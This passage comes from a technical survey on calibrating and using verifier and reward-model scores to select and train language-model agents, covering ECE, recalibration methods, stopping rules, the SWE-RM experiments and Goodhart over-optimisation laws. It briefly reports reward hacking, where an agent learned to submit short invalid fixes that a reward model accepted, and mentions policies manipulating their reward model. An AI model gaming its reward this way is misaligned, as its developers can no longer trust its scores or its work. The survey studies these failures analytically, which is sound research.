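so the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same for every pair. Suppose the preferred attempt at a booking scores 2 and the other scores −1. The function σ turns these scores into 0.88 and 0.27, which look like probabilities. If the model adds 3 to every score for this prompt, they become 0.99 and 0.88. The loss is 0.05 in both cases, but the worse attempt now has the value that the better one had before.

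Statisticians call such a constant non-identifiable, because no amount of comparison data can determine it. In a real model, the constants for different prompts aren't fully independent, since the same weights are used for every prompt, but nothing in the loss corrects them. A threshold such as 0.8 may therefore be strict on one task and lenient on another.

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how comparable scores are across prompts. They trained a reward model on four grades of user satisfaction extracted from real conversations. Its AUC was clearly higher than those of several models trained on pairs of responses when tested on 948 other responses, each labelled by whether the user reacted well or badly. The comparison favours their model somewhat, because the test labels came from the same kind of user feedback as its training data.

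A pairwise model can provide a calibrated probability of preference. If σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) is 0.7, people should prefer A in about 70% of such cases. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ECE as a common measure for these preference predictions. A low ECE for a reward model may therefore be unrelated to how often outputs are correct.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested calibration on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that gives reward models four responses to each prompt, one of them correct. They converted each model's four scores into shares that add up to 1, then checked whether responses with a share of 0.6, for example, were correct 60% of the time. Models with lower expected calibration error (ECE) also tended to choose the correct response more often, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories,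 it was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and instructions with precise constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in those last two categories because a small error can ruin a response. The same is true of most agent tasks. For example, a booking fails if one digit of the date is wrong.

These shares are not chances of success. They have to add up to 1, so even if all four attempts at a task had failed, at least one would get a share of 0.25 or more. This problem doesn't show up on the benchmark because it always includes a correct response. A model that gave every response 0.25 would have an ECE of zero there.

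*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibrated" in a sense even further from success rates. It defines a response's calibrated reward as the probability that the response scores higher than another response from the same policy to the same prompt, with ties counted as half. This reward is a rank, so the constant c(x) drops out and values are more comparable across prompts, but the average is 0.5 for every prompt, however hard. If an agent fails every attempt at a booking, its highest-scoring attempt will still have a calibrated reward close to 1.

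### Success labels, and the mix behind them

With enough data and a suitable model, training a verifier on success labels with cross-entropy loss pushes its scores towards calibration, but only for the mix of agents and tasks in the training data. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so the loss is lowest when the score for a group of similar trajectories equals the share of them that succeeded. Adding a constant to these scores would increase the loss.

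The verifier for bug-fixing agents described earlier illustrates the problem. Its developers trained it on equal numbers of successful and failed trajectories, while their agent succeeded on only 20.6% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified. Bayes' rule shows what such a change does to a score. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

odds of success given score s = [P(s | success) / P(s | failure)] × [p / (1 − p)],

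where p is the agent's success rate. The first factor is how much more common the score is among successes than among failures. If it stays the same while the success rate changes from p to p′, then

new odds = old odds × [p′ / (1 − p′)] / [p / (1 − p)].

If the verifier is calibrated on its balanced training mix, a score of 0.8 means the odds of success are 4 to 1. For the agent with a 20.6% success rate, the same score means odds of 4 × (0.206 / 0.794) ≈ 1.04, or a probability of 51%. The next table applies this rule to other scores and agents.

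| Score, calibrated at a 50% success rate | True probability if the agent succeeds 70% of the time | 20% of the time | 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

For an agent that rarely succeeds, even a score of 0.95 means no more than a 50% chance of success. Developers can correct for this if they know the new success rate, but the correction also assumes that the verifier scores the agent's failures the same way as those in the training data. WebJudge's different error rates on GPT-5 and Fara-7B show how badly this assumption can fail. A stronger agent succeeds more often, which makes a given score more trustworthy, but its failures can also be more convincing, which makes the score less trustworthy.

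A score is safe to read as a probability only for agents and tasks like those on which someone has checked its calibration. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), which studies models that control robots, accordingly estimates the Brier score from trajectories of the policy whose success is being predicted. If the policy is still training, its success rate and mistakes change, so the check can go out of date. Miscalibration may also harm training, which is why Shum and colleagues measure the expected calibration error of their coding verifiers.

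### Overestimation by process reward models

Process reward models score unfinished work. Developers often read such a score as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer, but that probability depends on which model finishes the solution. A strong model may complete a half-finished proof that a weak one would abandon, and the process reward model usually has no information about which model will continue.

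Park and colleagues tested this with six language models and a leading open process reward model for mathematics. They cut the solutions off at different steps, had the same language model continue from each point several times, and counted how often it reached the right answer. They then compared these success rates with the scores. The problems came from MATH500, which resembles the process reward model's training data, and from the harder AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. Three of the six models show the pattern:

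| Model | MATH500: success rate | ECE before repair | ECE after | AIME: success rate | ECE before repair | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 9% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 14% | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Nearly all of the error was overestimation, which Park and colleagues conclude is worse for weaker models and harder problems. Their figures show larger errors on harder problems for five of the six models. They also show larger errors for weaker models on MATH500, but on AIME the error was smallest for the weakest model and largest for R1-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length. Perhaps the process reward model gives high scores to long, fluent reasoning even when that reasoning doesn't lead to a correct answer.

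To correct the scores, Park and colleagues collected success rates in the same way for 500 other problems. They replaced the process reward model's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success probability, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% points, and trained it with a loss that weights overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 10% quantile, the loss weights an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so training pushes the prediction towards a value that the true probability exceeds about 90% of the time.

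The repair reduced the ECE for every model on both sets, although all the new training problems came from the easier set. The most impressive figure, an ECE of 0.004 for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, is the least informative because the model almost never solves an AIME problem. A verifier that always gave a score of zero would have about the same ECE.

Calibrated scores matter here because developers can use them to decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed to get at least one success with probability C is

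N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p),

rounded up. For C = 0.99, this is 7 attempts if p is 0.5 and 44 if p is 0.1. With the original scores, which were far too high, the formula called for about one attempt per MATH500 problem. Llama-3.2-1B then solved 23% of the problems, no more than without any selection, compared with 48% when it made 64 attempts at each. With the repaired scores it solved 46% and needed 64% of the attempts.

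Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two sources of error:

score − chance for the model in use = (score − chance for the labelling model) + (chance for the labelling model − chance for the model in use).

The labelling model is the one whose continuations supplied the training labels. If a verifier gives a score of 0.80 when the labelling model would succeed 75% of the time and the model in use would succeed 40% of the time, the score is 0.40 too high for the model in use. Of that error, 0.05 comes from imperfect prediction of the labelling model's success and 0.35 comes from the change of model. More training data of the same kind would reduce only the prediction error.

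Their method trains several scoring heads on one language model, gives more weight to those that best predict held-out data, and then shifts the weights towards the lower scores. On four benchmarks of problems that include images, it reduced the average ECE from 0.26 to 0.19, which is still a large error. Accuracy with best-of-16 selection, which uses only the order of the scores, rose from 55.0% to just 56.5%.

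All of this evidence comes from mathematics and similar problems. Park and colleagues name language-model agents as a case still to be tested.

### Recalibrating a score

The probabilities that language models give when asked directly can also be miscalibrated, at least when agents assess their own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. Calibration was best when the prompt told the model to look for bugs. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that models overestimated their success rates by 13 to 41 percentage points when asked before starting a command-line task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' confidence scores are useful for ranking but need recalibration before they can be read as probabilities.

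Recalibration means fitting a function that turns raw scores into probabilities, using labelled examples that played no part in training. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers,

q = σ(a × s + b),

where b shifts all the scores up or down and a makes them more or less extreme. Peng and colleagues fitted a and b on half of a benchmark's response pairs and measured the ECE on the other half. It was 2.8% for their model and 8.8% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. The s in their formula was the difference between two responses' scores, so q was the probability of choosing the better response, not the probability that a response was good.

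Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of success never decreases as the score rises, and finds the function that best fits the labels under that constraint. Suppose trajectories with scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 were a failure, a success, a failure and a success. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method pools them and assigns both their average, which gives probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. This flexibility requires more data, because a function fitted to few examples also fits the noise in them.

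Neither method can repair a wrong ranking. If a failed trajectory outscores a successful one, Platt scaling with a positive a keeps them in that order, and isotonic regression can at most make them tie. Recalibration could make verifier A in the first table perfect by mapping every score above 0.9 to 1 and all others to 0, but it could not improve verifier B. A verifier that ranks well is therefore more useful to a developer who has labelled examples than one that is merely calibrated.

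A single function also makes the same correction for every trajectory with a given score, so it can't remove a constant that differs between prompts, or lower the scores on hard tasks while leaving those on easy tasks alone. Park and colleagues compared their retrained output layer with isotonic regression and with temperature scaling, a variant of Platt scaling that adjusts only a. The two simpler methods often worked for weak models, whose scores were too high almost everywhere, but typically failed on AIME. The retrained layer did better because its correction could depend on the problem and the current step.

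### E-valuator: a limit on false alarms

Developers may want to stop an agent as soon as it is likely to fail, because every further step costs money. Suppose they accept stopping at most 1% of the runs that would have succeeded. Sadhuka and colleagues show why stopping every run whose calibrated score falls to 0.01 or below does not guarantee that limit.

Suppose 99,000 runs score 0.005 and 1,000 score 0.5. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 495 runs in the first group and 500 in the second will succeed. Stopping the first group loses 495 of the 995 successes, or about 50%. Calibration doesn't ensure that the developer's limit on the share of successful runs with low scores is met, because it only fixes the share of runs at each score that succeed. Checking after every step increases the loss, since each check could stop a run that would have succeeded.

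E-valuator turns the scores of any verifier into a stopping rule that respects such a limit. Sadhuka and colleagues call a stopped run that would have succeeded a false alarm, so their false alarm rate is a false negative rate in the terms used here. The method requires labelled runs that are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones, and the scores have to differ in some way between successes and failures. It then works as follows:

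1. Split the labelled runs at random into two halves.
2. With the first half, fit a simple classifier for each step that estimates the probability of success, g, from all the scores so far.
3. Convert this estimate into a ratio, M = [(1 − g) / g] × [p / (1 − p)], where p is the share of successes among the labelled runs. M is an estimate of how many times more likely the scores are in a failing run than in a successful one. If g is 0.2 and p is 0.6, M is 4 × 1.5 = 6.
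4. In the second half, take only the successful runs and record the highest M that each one reached at any step.
5. Set the threshold high enough that, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share α of successful runs will ever exceed it.
6. Stop a new run the first time its M passes the threshold.

The fourth step deals with the repeated checks. A run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest M exceeds the threshold, so a limit on the highest value covers every step of the run, however many there are. The limit holds even if the classifier is poor, although a poor classifier will catch fewer failures.

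The second half must contain at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs, where α is the false alarm rate and 1 − δ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, a false alarm rate of 10% requires 29 successes and a rate of 1% requires 299. With fewer, the threshold becomes infinite and the method never stops a run.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, with two tool-using agents and a model that reasons step by step. E-valuator stayed within the chosen limit on all six. The next table gives the results for a limit of 40% on HotpotQA, where an agent must combine facts from several documents.

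| Stopping rule | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the raw score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Raw score, with a threshold set as in steps 4 and 5 | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

In the middle row, a carefully chosen threshold keeps false alarms within the limit but misses most of the failures. The ratio M detects more of them because it uses the whole sequence of scores. As the example with 100,000 runs would suggest, recalibrating the scores with isotonic regression and stopping a run when its score fell below α did not reliably keep false alarms within the limit. On MATH, accuracy fell from 57% to 49% with E-valuator, which used 84% of the tokens. The other rules based on the verifier's score needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach about the same accuracy.

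The guarantee is an average over runs like the labelled ones, so a new agent or a different set of tasks requires new labels. It also doesn't limit the share of failures that get through, which was 22% on HotpotQA. A developer who worries more about accepted errors can instead set the threshold on failed runs, so that the false positive rate is at most α. A weaker verifier will then reject more good work.

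## Does poor calibration damage the agent that learns from the score?

A verifier that picks the best of several attempts only has to rank them correctly. When the same verifier supplies the reward in training, the sizes of its scores can matter too, because they affect how strongly training reinforces each attempt. Shum and colleagues concluded from experiments with bug-fixing agents that a verifier used for training needs to be well calibrated as well as good at ranking. Their results show that a verifier can select well and still ruin an agent in training, but not that poor calibration was the reason.

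### The SWE-RM experiments

Shum and colleagues first trained two verifiers on 20,000 labelled trajectories each. The mixed-data verifier learned from several agents' attempts at tasks from several collections, with two successes for every failure. The Claude-data verifier learned only from Claude Sonnet 4's attempts at tasks from one collection, with one success for every four failures.

Best-of-n selection raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points with the mixed-data verifier and by 4.5 points with the Claude-data verifier. But when the verifiers supplied the reward for training, training went smoothly with the mixed-data verifier and became unstable, then collapsed, with the Claude-data verifier.

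To explain the difference, the researchers compared the verifiers' AUC, which measures ranking, and their expected calibration error (ECE). The Claude-data verifier's AUC was 0.095 lower than the mixed-data verifier's, and its ECE was about three times as high. On eight randomly chosen tasks, the Claude-data verifier gave some successful attempts low scores and some failed ones high scores, while the mixed-data verifier's scores separated the two groups.

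Shum and colleagues then varied the training data to find a recipe that did well on all these measures. More data greatly improved calibration. A verifier trained on 500 examples had an ECE of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. Selection improved little beyond 25,000 examples, although the gap between the scores of successes and failures kept growing. The verifier also needed a long input window. It could score only 12.5% of the trajectories with a limit of 32,000 tokens, compared with 99.5% at 128,000.

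The final verifier, SWE-RM, then helped to train an agent built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agent made 16 attempts at each task, and each attempt earned SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, plus an amount that depended on the tests:

- reward = score + 1 if the tests passed
- reward = score − 0.5 if the agent did not finish
- reward = score otherwise.

The agent trained with this combined reward had a success rate of 54.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the agent trained with tests alone. The agent trained with SWE-RM's score alone improved quickly at first but fell behind later. The table gives the success rates on four other benchmarks.

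| Source of the reward | SWE-Bench Live (Lite) | SWE-Bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-Bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM and tests | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier alone | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The first three rewards gave similar results, but the poorly calibrated verifier left the agent with about half of SWE-RM's success rate on Terminal-Bench.

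### Ranking and calibration got worse together

The poorly calibrated verifier in the bottom row was a third model, trained on only 5,000 of Claude's attempts. Shum and colleagues describe it as comparable in selection but worse in both AUC and calibration. The Claude-data verifier was also worse in both, so neither comparison separates the effect of calibration from that of AUC. Both failed verifiers had also been trained only on Claude's attempts. They may have given too high a score to attempts containing some mistake that Claude rarely makes and the Qwen agent makes often. Training the Qwen agent on those scores would then have made the mistake more common.

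Calibration can vary without ranking, as another of the paper's experiments shows. Shum and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed and changed the ratio of successes to failures. These are the results on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max:

| Successes to failures in the training data | AUC | ECE | Success rate with best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
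| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The calibration error (ECE) varies more than fourfold, while AUC and selection performance barely change. The highest success rate even comes from a verifier with an ECE of 0.299. The pattern is the same for a smaller agent, Qwen3-Coder-Flash.

Base rates probably explain most of this miscalibration. At a 1:8 ratio of successes to failures, only 11% of the training examples are successes, but Qwen3-Coder-Max succeeds on 67% of its attempts, so the verifier's scores for those attempts are far too low. The Claude-data verifier, trained at 1:4, may have had the same problem, although it was overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others.

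The gap in AUC is hard to interpret too. Shum and colleagues pool 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks to compute AUC, but their training method compares attempts only within a task. If half of the attempts at every task succeeded, only one in 500 of the pooled success-failure pairs would come from the same task. Suppose a verifier gives a success 0.4 and a failure 0.3 on one task, and a success 0.9 and a failure 0.8 on another. It ranks the attempts within each task perfectly, but its pooled AUC is 0.75 because the failure at 0.8 scores higher than the success at 0.4. A low AUC can therefore come from differences between tasks that have no effect on training.

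### What cancels in training

Group-relative methods such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) have the agent make several attempts at a task and compare their rewards. Shum and colleagues used a variant called GSPO, which calculates the advantage of attempt i in the same way:

advantage of i = (reward of i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Now suppose the reward is the verifier's score, and the verifier distorts every score s for a task into αs + β, where α is positive. The mean becomes α × mean + β and the standard deviation becomes α × SD, so

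[αs + β − (α × mean + β)] / (α × SD) = (s − mean) / SD.

Adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them by a factor, doesn't change the updates, even if the constant and factor differ from task to task. A verifier can therefore be badly miscalibrated and still produce the same updates as a calibrated one. *SetGRPO* (2026) tested this on fixed groups of responses and found that shifting or rescaling all the rewards in a group had no systematic effect on the updates.

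Some methods subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. The constant β still cancels, but α sets how much weight a task gets. If one task's scores are twice as spread out as another's, its updates are twice as large.

Uneven distortions do not cancel. The table shows four attempts at one task, with the advantage of each in brackets.

| Outcome | Original score | Score halved, plus 0.5 | Odds divided by 16 | One failure overrated |
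|---|---|---|---|---|
| success | 0.90 (+1.26) | 0.95 (+1.26) | 0.36 (+1.64) | 0.90 (+0.70) |
| success | 0.70 (+0.63) | 0.85 (+0.63) | 0.13 (−0.02) | 0.70 (+0.11) |
| failure | 0.30 (−0.63) | 0.65 (−0.63) | 0.03 (−0.74) | 0.95 (+0.85) |
| failure | 0.10 (−1.26) | 0.55 (−1.26) | 0.01 (−0.88) | 0.10 (−1.66) |

Bayes' rule predicts that the verifier's odds will be divided by 16 when the ratio of successes to failures in its training data falls from 2:1 to 1:8. This keeps the order the same, but the second success loses its positive advantage, so training no longer reinforces it. Multiplying the odds by 16 instead gives the better of the two failures an advantage of +0.02, and a stronger distortion in that direction would reinforce the failure more. Even the miscalibration in the table of data ratios might therefore affect training, although it leaves the ranking intact.

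The last column is worse because the agent gets the most reward for a failed attempt. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) proposes rewarding attempts by their rank. That would remove any distortion that keeps the attempts in the right order, but it would not help here, because the failed attempt is ranked first.

### The theoretical argument for calibration

An appendix to the SWE-RM paper argues that calibrated scores give, on average, the same update as true outcomes. It uses a simpler training rule, in which each trajectory τ contributes its score s(τ) times ∇log π(τ). This second factor is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make τ more likely. If c(τ) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the claim is that calibration implies

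E[s(τ) ∇log π(τ)] = E[c(τ) ∇log π(τ)],

where E is the average over the agent's trajectories.

A perfectly calibrated verifier can still give the agent nothing to learn from. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of its attempts at a task, and the verifier scores every attempt 0.4. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but the average update is 0.4 × E[∇log π(τ)], which is zero because the probabilities of all trajectories must add up to 1 and cannot all rise together. The true outcomes would normally give a useful update. Calibration makes scores correct on average among trajectories with the same score. For the verifier's average update to match the one from true outcomes, successes and failures with the same score must also not pull the parameters in different directions.

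For the same reason, a constant error doesn't change the average update even under this simpler rule. Adding β to every score for a task adds β × 0 to that average, though it can make individual updates noisier.

The appendix is also wrong to claim that miscalibration always increases the variance of the updates, because its own formula includes a covariance term that can be negative. For example, halving all of a calibrated verifier's scores makes them miscalibrated but cuts the variance to a quarter.

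### When the scale matters again

Adding the verifier's score to a test result makes the scale of the scores matter again. Adding a constant to every score still has no effect, but multiplying the scores by a factor changes their weight relative to the tests. Scores that range from 0.1 to 0.9 on a task can separate two attempts by almost as much as passing the tests does, but if they range from 0.45 to 0.55, the differences in reward come almost entirely from the tests. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that GRPO is not invariant to such rescaling when it optimises a sum of rewards. Developers seem to pay little attention to the problem. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) found that fixed weighted sums are common but that few papers report normalising the rewards first.

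SWE-RM's combined reward limits the damage, since an attempt that passes the tests can't earn less than one that fails them. But if all 16 attempts get the same test result, the test term cancels and the verifier alone determines the update. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies even small differences in the verifier's scores. *ViRA* (2026) shows that if one of N correct attempts earns slightly less than the others, that attempt's advantage is −√(N − 1), however small the difference. With 16 attempts, a score of 0.98 instead of 0.99 gives an advantage of −3.87.

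With tests alone, such a group would produce no update. The verifier's contribution may be useful, for example if one failed attempt came close or the tests were too strict, but it may be noise, so *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

Thresholds are even more sensitive to calibration. With a threshold of 0.5, the original scores in the table give the right verdict on all four attempts. Halving the scores and adding 0.5 makes all four pass, while dividing the odds by 16 makes all four fail. If the verdict is the reward, the agent learns nothing from either version on this task. If the threshold filters training data, the first version lets in two failures and the second discards two successes.

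The effect of a distortion thus depends on how developers use the score:

| Use of the score | Constant added to all scores for a task | All scores for a task multiplied by a positive factor | Uneven distortion that keeps the order | Wrong order within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | No effect | No effect | No effect | Harmful if a failure comes out on top |
| Training on normalised scores | No effect | No effect | Can be harmful | Harmful |
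| Training on score plus test result, normalised | No effect | Changes the weight of the tests | Can be harmful | Harmful |
| Accepting scores above a threshold | Can be harmful | Can be harmful | Can be harmful | Can be harmful |
| Averaging scores to estimate a success rate | Harmful | Harmful | Usually harmful | No effect if the average is right |

### Later evidence and a decisive experiment

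Training can collapse without miscalibrated scores. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents with rewards from a model that predicts whether a fix would pass the tests. The reward was either 0 or 1, so there was no finer score that could be miscalibrated. The agent improved steadily when the model reasoned before its verdict. Without the reasoning, the agent learned to submit short, invalid fixes that the model accepted. In a comparison with 4,000 training examples, reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 58% to 71%. Sun and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's low precision.

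An agent can also learn from uncalibrated scores. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rewarded an agent with rubric scores for the first 40 steps of each attempt. The paper points out that an error in these scores does no harm if it is the same for all the attempts being compared. Among pairs of attempts with different test results, the rubric agreed with the tests on which was better only 60.9% of the time. Yet the trained agent solved 51.6% of the test tasks, compared with 49.7% after training on test results and 44.5% before training. The lead over test-based training is small and could be due to chance, since the reported uncertainty doesn't include variation between training runs. The rubrics also drew on earlier test results for the same tasks.

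An imperfect verifier can ruin an agent or help it. Using a simplified mathematical model, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the effect of an error depends on what the agent already does. Overrating an output that the agent almost never produces has little effect over a limited period of training. An error also tends to do little harm if the output's score stays below the agent's average reward. Yao and colleagues add that errors partly average out over many tasks if they push the agent in different directions, but not if they keep pushing it the same way. A small amount of consistent error could therefore do more damage than a larger amount of scattered error, and neither AUC nor ECE would distinguish the two.

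No later study appears to have repeated the SWE-RM comparison with ranking held fixed. The most direct test would apply Platt scaling to the Claude-data verifier's scores, with the curve fitted to labelled attempts by the agent in training. This would correct much of the calibration error without changing the order of any two scores. Researchers would then train the agent again, refitting the curve as the agent improves. The corrected scores should prevent or at least delay the collapse if miscalibration caused it, but the agent should collapse again if the cause was wrong rankings.

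The reverse test would distort the scores of the mixed-data verifier. Adding a random constant to each task's scores should change nothing. Dividing the odds by 16 would show how much an uneven distortion matters on its own. Each version would need several training runs and a check of the true outcome that is not used in the reward. Before training, the researchers could also measure how often each verifier gives an attempt an advantage with the wrong sign, as *AgentOmnia* (2026) recommends, to see whether this predicts a collapse better than ECE does.

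A first experiment could save resources by using two verifiers from Shum and colleagues' experiments. On Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts, the two had nearly equal AUCs (0.765 and 0.766) and best-of-32 success rates (71.4% and 71.8%), but their calibration errors were 0.107 and 0.033, about the same threefold gap as between the two early verifiers.

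## Why does optimising a learned score first help and then hurt?

When developers train or select an agent on a verifier's score, the agent usually improves at first, because a high score is more often right than wrong. If they keep optimising, the true outcome can get worse while the score still rises. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, whose best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

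### Two laws of over-optimisation

Tracing the whole rise and fall takes far more human judgements than researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, which they call the gold score, as the truth. This model picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked both the smaller model's score and the gold score.

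They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model had moved from where it started. If π₀ is the original policy and π the optimised one, the KL divergence is

KL = average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)] over outputs y of the optimised policy.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy that always produces an output it used to produce once in 1,000 attempts has moved by log 1,000 = 6.9 nats. Best-of-n selection also defines a policy, and if no scores are tied, its divergence depends only on n:

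KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The results follow simple curves when written in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the original policy's gold score set to 0, the two laws are

- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d).

The constant a describes how much optimisation helps at first, and b describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce the benefit later. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 attempts, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

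The best-of-n curve, ad − bd², peaks at d = a/(2b), where its derivative a − 2bd is zero and the gold score is a²/(4b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5 (d² = 6.25 nats), or about 1,400 attempts.

| Attempts | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
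| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of attempts, so both the gains and the losses come slowly. The gain reaches 79% of its maximum at 16 attempts, and after peaking it is still at 81% of that maximum at a million attempts.

For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at log d = a/b − 1 and its height is bd. The peak's position is very sensitive to b. With a = 1, halving b from 0.4 to 0.2 moves the peak from 20 nats to about 3,000, while the best-of-n peak moves only from 1.6 to 6.25.

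Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed about the same for all reward model sizes, and b shrank smoothly as size increased. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

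Many developers add a KL divergence penalty to the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. In these experiments the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early, because the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in score, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

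The laws describe averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 attempts, the answer that a small reward model scored highest was the correct one, a sponge. With 30 it was a sentence about stirring liquids, and with 100 a description of a tornado. The reward model's score for the top answer rose from 0.23 to 0.65 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.15 to −0.34. With 30,000 attempts, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold score had risen again to 0.55.

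Gao and colleagues also used their law to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model during training. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same, the total is

k × (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k),

so retraining adds bd log k. They did not test this prediction, and it has to break down for large k, where each round is very short.

### Noise reduces the gain but does not reverse it

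The simplest explanation for disappointing results is that selection favours lucky errors. Let V be an output's true quality, X the verifier's error and V + X its score. If V and X are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of an output with score c is

E[V | V + X = c] = E[V] + (c − E[V] − E[X]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Suppose quality and error both average 0, with variances of 1 and 0.25. The last factor is then 0.8, so an output that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1.6, and one that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.4. The shortfall grows from 0.4 to 0.6, but expected quality still rises with the score, so independent noise of this kind can't explain a decline.

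*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) applies the same model to best-of-n. If score and quality have a correlation of ρ, the selected output's expected quality is ρ times the expected highest score, or about ρ√(2 log n) standard deviations. This also explains why Gao and colleagues' curves start out roughly proportional to d, since log n is close to the KL divergence plus 1. A verifier with a correlation of 0.5 achieves half the gain of a perfect one for any given number of attempts, and it needs about 32 attempts to match what a perfect verifier achieves with 4.

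### Where the decline comes from

True quality falls only if the score's errors are largest in the outputs that optimisation leads to. Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) to discuss how this can happen. Manheim and Garrabrant call selection on noise "regressional" Goodhart.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy will then write answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart accounts for most of the decline they measured. They also think b shrinks as the reward model grows because larger models are more robust on unfamiliar outputs.

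Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Careful agents may write detailed final reports, for example, but a more detailed report doesn't make the work more careful. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this and warned that their scaling laws might break down for stronger ones.

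In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak if further optimisation is useless and strong if it is harmful. They prove that whether the law is weak or strong depends on how often very large errors occur.

### Heavy-tailed errors

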